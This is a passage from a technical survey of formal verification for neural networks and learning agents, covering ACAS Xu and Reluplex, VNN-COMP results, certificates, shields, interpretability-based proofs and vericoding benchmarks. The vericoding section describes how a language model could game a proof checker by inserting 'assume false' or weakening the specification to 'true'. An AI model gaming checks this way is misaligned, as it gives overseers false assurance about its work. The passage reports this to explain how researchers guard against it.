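This is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum over the clauses and the sum over the variables. Some input makes both sums 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for finding counterexamples in every network would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

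Checking a proposed counterexample is easy by comparison. Given a list of the active neurons, a linear program quickly determines whether any input activates exactly those neurons and violates the claim.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. It may still be possible to prove things about particular programs. The theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs, because such a network has no loops and divides its input space into finitely many regions on which it is linear. An algorithm can therefore verify such a network, though it may take far too long. Rice's theorem does apply to transformers that may generate any number of intermediate tokens.

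### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice between the simulated cases.

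Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming. It represents each neuron's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the neuron's activation function. It corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Often it had to split only about 10% of the neurons, because tighter bounds on the variables then determined which case applied to each of the others.

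The researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. None of the general-purpose solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each.

The realistic properties took much longer. One required that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days altogether, and ran out of time on the other four. Two other properties required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft straight ahead. Reluplex proved both, for 42 networks each, in about 11 hours altogether.

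Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but people later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property was stricter than necessary, and a verifier cannot correct an error in the specification.

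### The 2026 competition

The aircraft networks are now a standard test in a yearly competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the aircraft networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of these tools, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for most questions.

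The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Its results varied greatly between kinds of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
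| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 is over a thousand times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. The region $X$ also matters. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only a single pixel can vary, and when inputs vary little, most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the region, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. Transformers also multiply neuron values in their attention layers, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU.

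The overall rate of 94% depends on which questions people submitted. Konstantin Kaulen submitted questions about image classifiers that he had trained specifically to be provably robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers and had run out of time on 5% of them. For one of the wider networks, it had run out of time on 14%. In the competition, which used a selection weighted towards hard cases, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of 60.

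The accuracy that could be proved for these networks was well below their measured accuracy. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel would cause an error. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Can we trust a verifier that says "proved"?

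Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although its developers had a language model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

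The competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the answer "proved" is much harder to check. The organisers mark it as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer questions, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200, while the winner claimed only 123. ACT may be right, since nobody found a counterexample. But the people who set these questions had already removed the cases in which a standard attack finds one, and they warn that the test may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers.

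One remedy is to include questions with known answers. Edoardo Manino submitted 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and four tools answered all 100 correctly. Another remedy is to require each verifier to output a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### From single decisions to whole runs

The claim $N(x) \in Y$ is about one decision, but the requirements on the delivery robot are about entire runs, so to prove them we also need a model of how the robot moves. Let $s$ be the current state and $s'$ the state after the robot takes the action its policy outputs.

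For a safety property, we can look for a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ that gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- $B(s) \le 0$ for every state in which the robot can start.
- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(s') \le 0$.

Suppose a robot starts between 2 and 10 metres from a stairwell and drives towards a shelf that is 1 metre from the stairwell. In each step the policy halves the robot's distance to the shelf, so a robot at distance $d$ from the stairwell moves to $d' = (d + 1)/2$. Let $B = 1 - d$, which is at most −1 at the start and at least 1 in the stairwell, where $d \le 0$. If $B \le 0$ before a step, then $d \ge 1$, so $d' \ge 1$ and $B \le 0$ after the step too. By induction, the robot never enters the stairwell, however long it runs.

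To prove a liveness property, we need a ranking function, which is a function $V$ that is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount in every step until the robot reaches its goal. If the goal is to get within 10 centimetres of the shelf, we can use $V = d - 1$. Outside the goal, $V$ is above 0.1 and each step halves it, so it falls by more than 0.05. A robot that starts 10 metres from the stairwell therefore reaches the goal in fewer than 180 steps. It actually takes seven, but any finite limit is enough for the proof. The fixed amount is essential. If the goal were to touch the shelf exactly, $V$ would still fall in every step, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the robot would never arrive.

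For realistic robots, people can rarely guess such functions, so researchers train a second network as the certificate. Each condition is about a single step, so checking it is a standard verification problem for a network that combines the policy, the model of the robot's motion and the certificate. If training produces a bad certificate, the verifier can't prove the conditions.

The 2026 competition included an experiment of this kind with a model of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The certificate was a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use much like a ranking function to prove that a system settles into a desired state. Each of the 80 questions covered a ring of states in which the function's value lies between two limits. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool produced a proof, although the network had only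 275 parameters. In a separate test with twelve questions about safety certificates for various control tasks, six met their conditions and six didn't.

We can also verify a robot's behaviour without a certificate by calculating which states it might reach after each step. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, divide the possible starting states into regions and use a verifier such as Verisig to try to prove that every run from each region satisfies a temporal formula about real-valued quantities such as position and speed. They did this for an underwater vehicle and for a simulated car that must climb a hill.

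Verifiers of this type are sound but incomplete. If a region passes, every run from it satisfies the formula. If it doesn't pass, the policy may still be correct, because the calculation overestimates the set of reachable states. Each overestimate also enlarges the starting set for the next step, so long runs are especially hard to verify.

### How understanding a network shortens the proof

Branch and bound does not use any explanation of how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find one by working out which algorithm the network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an explanation can help prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. They studied small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to return the largest of $K$ numbers.

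Suppose $K$ is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. We could run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy, but with ten numbers there would be over $10^{18}$ inputs, too many to run.

Suppose we have found that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each pair of numbers, we can check how much more attention the larger one gets, which takes at most 4,096 comparisons. We can also check for each number whether attending to it raises the score of the right answer. If the extra attention is always large enough to outweigh the influence of the other numbers, we have proved that the network is right on every input, without having to run it on them all.

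The shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound. It combines the worst case for attention with the worst case for copying, even if no single input produces both. As a result, it can't count some inputs that the network gets right, so it may establish an accuracy well below the true one. The range of 0 to 2 for the two sensor neurons was too wide for the same reason.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade an explanation. For example, if someone claims that the network attends to the largest number, but it actually divides its attention between 62 and 63, a proof based on the claim will fail for inputs containing both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way because the method rewards those that are accurate and simple. It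 also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a short proof could use. The proof must therefore assume the worst case for all of them. Ten errors of size 0.1 could add up to 1 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs their total would typically be about 0.3. In a network with many layers, these worst-case assumptions compound. Gross and colleagues suggest that one might settle for estimates of the typical case, but these would not guarantee the worst case.

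Their transformers also lacked two standard components: the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers and the normalisation of each layer's values. Even so, the researchers couldn't significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying.

More recent work has moved towards pretrained language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in which a short symbolic program replaces one selected circuit that handles quotation marks. The proofs show, among other things, that the resulting circuit is equivalent to the program on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. They don't apply to the original GPT-2, as the paper states.

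*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to sets of similar inputs in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. To prove that an attention head always gives the most weight to the same word, it is enough to compare the scores before softmax, because softmax doesn't change their order. The proofs could distinguish two heads when $X$ was a set built from paraphrases of a sentence, but not when $X$ was a small ball around an input.

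### The distance to frontier language models

As of 2026, no one has published a proof that a frontier language model meets a broad specification of its behaviour, such as never helping with a cyberattack. The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the best-established verifier still left 77 of 200 questions about them unanswered. A frontier language model has at least a million times as many parameters.

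The inputs are also hard to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5,000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a small ball around the network's internal representation of one prompt doesn't correspond to the other prompts a user might write. Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to write a specification that expresses "helping with a cyberattack" as a condition on the output.

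A set of questions called safeNLP shows how far current verifiers get with language. A language model first turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the classifier. The region $X$ is the smallest box that contains the lists for various rewordings of a sentence, and the claim to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

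α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions, but it proved only 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a box also contains points that no sentence produces. In the other direction, a proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. So even a complete set of proofs would leave open how the system responds to a phrasing that nobody thought of.

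### Rounding errors and real aircraft

Most proofs treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. One could object that a proof that assumes real numbers does not cover the network as computers run it.

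Verifiers can make rounding errors too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but didn't guarantee they were correct.

In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within $X$, and the organisers check the output by running the network with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the specification only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

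Engineers can handle much of the problem by leaving a margin. If they prove that an output stays below 0.9 in real arithmetic and that rounding changes it by at most 0.01, the computed output stays below 0.91. A verifier can also round its lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its rounding errors never make a false claim look true. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. For small networks, a verifier can work with an exact formula for the bit operations.

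A margin for rounding doesn't cover errors in the model of the world. In the quadrotor experiment, the equations of motion came from another network trained to approximate how a quadrotor moves, so the 68 proofs are about that approximation. They would carry over to a real quadrotor if someone bounded the approximation's errors and proved the certificate's conditions with enough margin to cover them. Engineers can estimate those errors from test flights, but applying the estimate to a flight in stronger wind is again an inductive step.

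## How can a guarantee hold while the agent goes on learning?

If the delivery robot retrains its network after performing poorly in a crowded corridor, an earlier proof that it never enters the stairwell no longer applies. Ken Frith raised this problem about systems that change themselves.

Engineers can keep a guarantee valid while the agent learns by allowing only learning steps that preserve the guaranteed property, verifying the agent again after each step, putting a verified component between the learner and the world, or checking each of the learner's outputs before anyone uses it.

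### Learning steps that preserve a property

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011, first version 2000), Gordon looked for learning steps that can't break a property the agent already has. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Gordon considered the law too general to verify directly and wanted to replace it with testable properties such as "never delete a user's file".

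Gordon's agents follow plans represented as finite automata. Before deployment, an evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans, changes them at random and keeps those that perform well. Engineers then verify the best plan and repair it if necessary. In the field, the agent keeps changing its plan, one small step at a time.

The main example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a relay rover, which takes them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Gordon wanted these properties:

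- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{relay rover delivers} \wedge \text{lander transmits})$
- $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{far rover delivers} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{lander receives})$

The formula about transmitting is a safety property, and the one about receiving is a liveness property. Two of the plans have only two states and the third has three, but Gordon thought most readers couldn't tell by looking at them whether the properties hold. A model checker, which searches all the joint states the agents can reach, confirmed that both properties hold.

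Deleting a transition from a plan can only remove runs, so every property that held for all the old runs holds for all the remaining ones. This is also why adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If its transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without anyone having to verify the plan again.

This holds for liveness because Gordon counts only infinite sequences of actions as runs. Suppose the delivery robot's plan is a loop of three actions: pick up a parcel, drive to the office, hand the parcel over. If we delete "drive", the robot can't deliver what it has picked up, but the delivery formula is still true of all the plan's runs because there aren't any. Gordon notes that the learner has to check separately that its plan still allows some run. An engineer also has to rule out dead ends. If the robot could also wait for ever without picking anything up, the shortened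 plan would pass the check but could still leave the robot stranded with a parcel.

Liveness can fail when the learner reroutes an action. Suppose "drive" now leaves the robot in the state it was already in, so that it can only drive again. The robot can't do anything it couldn't do before, so it still never enters the stairwell. But after picking up a parcel, it now drives forever. Gordon proved that an agent can reroute an action to its current state, or to a state it could already move to from there, without breaking a property that forbids actions. The same change may break a property that requires a response, and adding a new transition may break either kind.

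The result about rerouting holds for a single plan, but when several agents each change their own plans, rerouting can break a safety property too. Suppose the lander used to switch to receiving after it transmitted, and now it stays ready to transmit. The team can then reach a joint state in which the relay rover is ready to deliver and the lander is still transmitting. In that state the rover can only deliver and the lander may transmit, and the safety formula forbids that combination. Deletion remains safe for teams of any size.

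The properties hold whether or not the learner had a good reason for the change. They would still hold if the lander had wrongly concluded from one bad reading that its transmitter was broken. However, an agent that only deletes behaviours can learn to avoid a slippery corridor but can't learn to use a new lift. Neural networks also have no obvious equivalent of deletion, since one training step changes many weights and may add some behaviours while removing others.

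### Verifying again after each change

When a change might break a property, Gordon's methods recheck only the affected part of the plan. Suppose the plan moves from state A to state B on one action, and the learner now allows a second action to do the same. The agent could already reach B, so the earlier proof covers everything after that. For a safety property, the method only has to check that the new action isn't forbidden, which takes no longer for a large plan than for a small one.

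Liveness needs two further checks. If the old action was a response, such as handing over a parcel, a run that uses the new action might skip that response. Gordon's test rejects the change unless the new action is also a response. It also rejects any new action that requires a response. These checks are fast but can reject acceptable changes, because the parcel might still have reached its owner later in the run.

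Gordon timed the incremental methods on random plans for three agents with 45 states each. After an arbitrary change to one transition, rebuilding the joint plan and checking it from scratch took 0.40 seconds for safety properties and 0.77 seconds for liveness properties. The incremental methods were about 230 times faster for safety and 8 times faster for liveness. In the worst case they have to search as much as a full check does, because one new transition can make the whole plan reachable.

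The usually quoted speed-up of half a billion times comes from the overcautious liveness test, which took about 6 microseconds where the full check took 48 minutes. On these plans, half of the test's verdicts were false alarms. The full check also looked for every violation, finding over 12,000 on average, so a version that stopped at the first would probably have narrowed the gap. Gordon points out that an agent can still try a long series of changes with the fast test in less time than one full check takes.

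Gordon, by then named Diana Spears, later told MIRI that her test plans were tiny compared with those of real agents, and that she had found logic-based methods hard to scale up throughout her career. She had changed her mind about the best way forward and now leaned towards checking systems while they run.

A training step usually changes nearly all of a neural network's weights, which makes it harder to recheck only the part that changed. But each weight changes only slightly, so a verifier can save the list of cases from its last proof and try the same cases on the new weights. It can also prove the claim in advance for a whole range of weights.

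Suppose the output of the two-sensor network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ must stay below 1.05, and each of its six weights can move by up to 0.01. If $a \ge b$, the first neuron outputs at most 1.01 and the second at most 0.02, so the network outputs at most $1.01 \times 1.03$, or about 1.04. The case $a < b$ is symmetrical. The learner can therefore adjust the weights within this range as often as it likes without a new proof. This works only because the limit is above the original network's maximum output of 1. If the limit were 1, even a tiny increase in certain weights would violate it. With millions of weights, the worst-case effects of all the changes add up, so a verifier can approve only a very narrow range.

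### A shield around the learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get more reward. A shield is a filter between the policy and the motors. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

It isn't enough to block the last step before an accident. A robot travelling at full speed one metre from the stairwell isn't in the stairwell yet, but if it needs two metres to stop, no action can keep it out. Engineers therefore work backwards through a model of the environment:

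1. They list all the states that meet the safety requirement.
2. They cross out every state in which each available action might lead off the list.
3. They repeat this until there is nothing left to cross out. The states that remain form the winning region.
4. While the robot runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain, according to the model, to keep it in the winning region.

If the policy proposes an action that isn't permitted, the shield substitutes one that is, such as the permitted action the policy rates highest. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state in the region. By induction, a robot that starts in the region stays in it. This argument doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it still holds as the policy learns.

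*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1), a part of LTL that can also express liveness goals that the system must reach again and again. A program can compute a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas full LTL takes doubly exponential time. The winning region leaves out states from which the goals might become unreachable, so such a shield would keep the delivery robot out of a lift that could trap it. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their shield keeps liveness achievable but doesn't enforce it. The robot could circle the lobby for ever without delivering anything, because delivery would still be possible.

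A GR(1) specification also states what it assumes about the environment. In one of their case studies, a pump keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. It has two requirements:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{highwater} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{pump}) \qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{methane} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\mathit{pump})$$

The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, so the specification assumes that the two never occur together. Under that assumption, the shield enforces both rules and otherwise leaves the choice to the learner, which might save money by pumping when electricity is cheap. If high water and methane do occur together, the specification no longer determines what the shield does.

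Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that watches for such events. When an assumption fails, an inductive logic programming system learns new assumptions from what happened and weakens the requirements if it has to. A synthesis tool then computes a new shield while the system runs. They tested this on the pump and on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. They report that learners with an adaptive shield kept near-optimal rewards and complied perfectly with the logical requirements, while fixed controllers often got far lower rewards.

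Perfect compliance is less reassuring after a repair, because the requirements may have become weaker. One possible repair for the pump would require pumping only if the water is high and there is no methane. The system can always comply with that, but the mine may flood. An engineer can at least read the new formula and object to it, which isn't possible with a change to a network's weights. The guarantee also has a gap, since the monitor can react only once the assumption has failed. The new assumptions come from a few observations, so the repaired shield depends on an inductive step that the original proof didn't need.

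### A small agent that makes the decisions

In his conversation with Muehlhauser, Michael Fisher proposed another way to limit how much of a system needs a proof, which is to build the system in layers. The top layer is a rational agent, meaning one that has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain those reasons if necessary. It works with logical rules about beliefs, desires and intentions. The layers below it contain planners and control systems, which may be very complex. The agent gets options from a planner and chooses between them, and engineers verify only the agent.

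Fisher thought that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that proofs about them don't scale as well. Verifying a very large agent is probably infeasible, so he wanted the agent to be as small as possible. He hoped that a problem that might otherwise take 100,000 rules could be expressed in a logical language with 1,000 or even 100. His conversations with aerospace and automotive engineers gave him the impression that designs like this were becoming more common, but he had no firm figures.

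He was talking about planners, but the lower layers could also contain networks that keep learning. The proof about the agent would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how those layers produce their options. For the delivery robot, the proof might show that the agent never chooses a route it believes leads through the stairwell. If a retrained camera network then mistakes the stairwell for a corridor, the robot falls even though the agent chose correctly given its beliefs. A shield has the same weakness, since it also needs something to translate sensor readings into statements like "the stairwell is ahead".

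### Programs that come with proofs

If the learner's output is a program, a machine can check a proof about the program before anyone runs it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet formal specifications. In one task, the program must add two numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be another such list, whose value is the sum of the two inputs. A proof covers lists of every length, which no set of tests could do.

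The model sees the specification and writes the program and the proof. A proof checker either accepts them or returns error messages, and the model can try again, usually up to five attempts in all. There were over 2,000 tasks in each of three languages:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

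Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to find the steps itself. So *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the main barrier as syntax in Dafny and Verus, but search in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must deal with machine-level details, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. They think the models did worst in Lean mainly because their Lean training had focused on mathematics.

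Models have improved quickly at an easier task, supplying the missing proof hints for an existing Dafny program. The best result on a standard set of 782 programs was 68% in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues got 89% from a single model a year later. Breen, Letson and colleagues (*AxDafny*, 2026) reached 92.7% with a system that repeatedly revises its work in response to the checker's errors. They also had it write whole programs for 250 competition problems, and found that passing the checker is different from passing ordinary tests. For example, a program can meet its specification and still be too slow to use.

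Here the guarantee rests on the checker, so developers can retrain the model every night or replace it without losing the guarantee. But the checker must restrict what the model may write. A model could insert "assume false", and since a contradiction entails everything, the checker would accept any program. It could also replace the requirement with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked changes to the specification and searched the answers for such tricks. Among the successes they inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones, so some of the proofs established less than the task's author wanted.

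Checking every output guarantees safety but not liveness, meaning that the system never returns a program that fails its specification but may return no program at all. For three quarters of the Lean tasks, no model produced anything that passed. This matters little to a programmer who can wait or write the code by hand, but a robot approaching a stairwell needs a safe action to fall back on while the checker rejects its plans.

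### What each guarantee rests on

| Method | What the proof relies on | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe learning steps | A correct proof about the original plan | The agent can learn little that is new | Whether the changed plan is any use |
| Repeated verification | An accurate model of the environment | Time before each update | What to do when the verifier runs out of time |
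| Shield | Environment assumptions and correct labels for what the sensors detect | Building the model and computing the winning region | Whether the agent ever finishes its task |
| Small verified agent | True reports from the layers below | Keeping all important decisions in a few rules | Whether the agent's beliefs are true |
| Checked outputs | A sound checker and a fixed specification | Rejected outputs | Whether any output will pass |

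The guarantee for checked programs is the strongest, because their inputs and outputs are already formal objects and the proof needs no model of the physical world. But most of those programs were under 100 lines, and few of a robot's requirements are about lists of numbers. For the stairwell, a shield is probably the best choice. Its model needs little more than the robot's position, speed and braking distance, and it stays accurate unless someone changes the robot or the building. The requirement to deliver every parcel is harder to guarantee, because none of these methods ensures that a freely learning policy finishes its task. The owners would have to measure how often it does, or hand control to a verified plan when it takes too long.

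### Proposals for learning and verifying together

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards fails when the environment and the goals keep changing. In Delgrange's view, current shields and certificates don't solve this because they need an accurate model in advance, require fully known dynamics, or don't scale. The paper, a research agenda with no experiments, proposes that an agent should learn a model of its world in a form that a verifier can analyse, and that the verifier's results should guide the learning.

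Delgrange wants to extend an existing method called safe policy improvement. The agent keeps all the models of the world that are plausible given its data, and it accepts a new policy only if the policy is an improvement in every model. Suppose a shortcut saves the delivery robot a minute per trip, a collision loses it an hour, and the old route is free of collisions. The shortcut is worth taking if fewer than one trip in 60 ends in a collision. After ten trips on the shortcut without a collision, a collision rate of up to 26% is still plausible at the usual 95% level, so the robot must reject the shortcut. It needs about 180 trips without a collision before it can accept the shortcut.

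This shows why the method needs so much data. It also leaves open who makes the 180 trips, since the robot's current policy avoids the shortcut. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and only as long as traffic on the shortcut stays the same. Delgrange says safe policy improvement works for problems small enough to list in a table, with data collected beforehand. Recent work has extended the theory to deep networks, but has not provided practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

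Delgrange therefore wants the agent to keep track of where its model is reliable. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied on the model's prediction would approve the route, but Delgrange's would mark it as uncertified until the robot had collected enough data there. Existing estimates of a model's error are poorly suited to this, because they tend to assume either that the data always come from the same source or that the agent has already explored everywhere.

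For entirely new situations, Delgrange suggests using a language model. If something blocks the corridor, for example, the language model revises the specification and writes a small program that describes the changed warehouse. A model checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to correct its work. The robot then acts on the result and collects more observations for the next round. The model checker can prove that a route avoids collisions in the warehouse the program describes. But the program is a hypothesis about the real warehouse, and the proof won't show whether the language model has left out a forklift.

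## Where do specifications for learned behaviour come from?

All these guarantees start from a requirement that someone has written as a formula. For the stairwell, the formula took one line. But people often train a system because they can't write down the rule they want it to follow, and then a verifier may have nothing to check the system against.

### Checkmate and pedestrians

Chess programs avoid this problem. Nobody knows how to write down a rule for choosing good moves, so programmers let a network learn one. But the rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so anyone can check whether the program has won. Similarly, the delivery robot may need a complicated policy to avoid the stairwell, but the specification "not in the stairwell" is simple.

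For a pedestrian detector, the definition of success is missing too. The detector takes a camera image and reports whether it shows a pedestrian. To specify that the report is correct, we need a formula that is true of exactly those arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian. Even if we could express "head" and "legs" in pixels, the definition "an upright shape with a head above two legs" would leave out a child in a pushchair and a man bending down to tie his shoe, and would include a life-size poster of a person on a bus shelter. Each correction would probably need further corrections. If someone finished the formula, a program could evaluate it on every image, so there would be little reason to train a detector.

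In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry say that formal specifications for learned components are hard to write, and may be impossible to write if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

Developers usually have a large set of photographs that people have labelled. The labels are a specification of a kind, because we can check a detector against them. But they cover only the photographs in the set, and Mitchell's proof about unbiased learners shows that labels alone don't determine how any other photograph should be classified.

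### Requirements that don't define a pedestrian

We can still require that tiny changes to a photograph leave the answer alone. Let $f(x)$ be the detector's answer for the photograph $x$, and let each pixel have a brightness from 0 to 255. If $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, the requirement is

$$\text{if } |\delta_i| \le 2 \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } f(x + \delta) = f(x).$$

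This is local robustness, and verifiers can prove it for some networks. The formula doesn't mention pedestrians or require $f(x)$ to be right, so a detector that misses a woman in the photograph still satisfies it, as long as it also misses her after every small change to the image.

A survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, also gives a global version, which requires the same for every $x$. Taken literally, this requirement is too strong. We can change a photograph of a man on a crossing into one of the same crossing empty in at most 128 steps, altering each pixel by at most two levels per step. If no step may change the answer, the detector must give both photographs the same answer. We can connect any two images in this way, so a yes/no detector satisfies the global requirement only if it gives every image the same answer. A usable version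 has to leave out images near the borderline or apply only to realistic images, and "realistic image" is no easier to define than "pedestrian".

The survey describes several other requirements that compare a network's answers with one another. Semantic invariance, for example, requires that a car detector's answer not change when the car appears larger or further to the left. Monotonicity applies to cases such as loans, where a network shouldn't approve only the lower-earning of two applicants who are otherwise alike. People can write these requirements down because they don't have to say which answer is correct. For the same reason, a pedestrian detector that always answers "no" would pass any test of robustness or invariance.

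An input-output relation is more expressive. It has the form $\forall x, y.\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, y)$, where $y$ is the network's output for $x$. Engineers could write such relations for the aircraft networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, which made conditions like "the other aircraft is far away and slow" easy to state. For a network that takes camera images, one could require the answer "can't tell" whenever every pixel is black, but there are few other cases where the right answer is obvious from the pixels.

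### Specifying the car instead

Seshia and colleagues suggest changing the problem. Formally specifying the detector may be unnecessary, they argue, if we specify the behaviour of the whole car. The later survey gives this formula for an automatic braking system:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{moving} \rightarrow \mathit{dist}(\mathit{car}, \mathit{obstacle}) > \Delta\big)$$

In words, whenever the car is moving, its distance from any obstacle is greater than some minimum $\Delta$. The formula belongs to signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to continuously varying quantities such as distance and speed.

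This formula helps distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second), takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 7 metres before it starts braking and 14 metres while braking. If $\Delta$ is 1 metre, the detector has to find a stationary person before the car is within 22 metres of her. Missing her at 80 metres does no harm if the detector finds her at 60. Robustness does not take this distance into account. Seshia and colleagues caution in the survey that conditions derived in this way only guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification of the detector itself.

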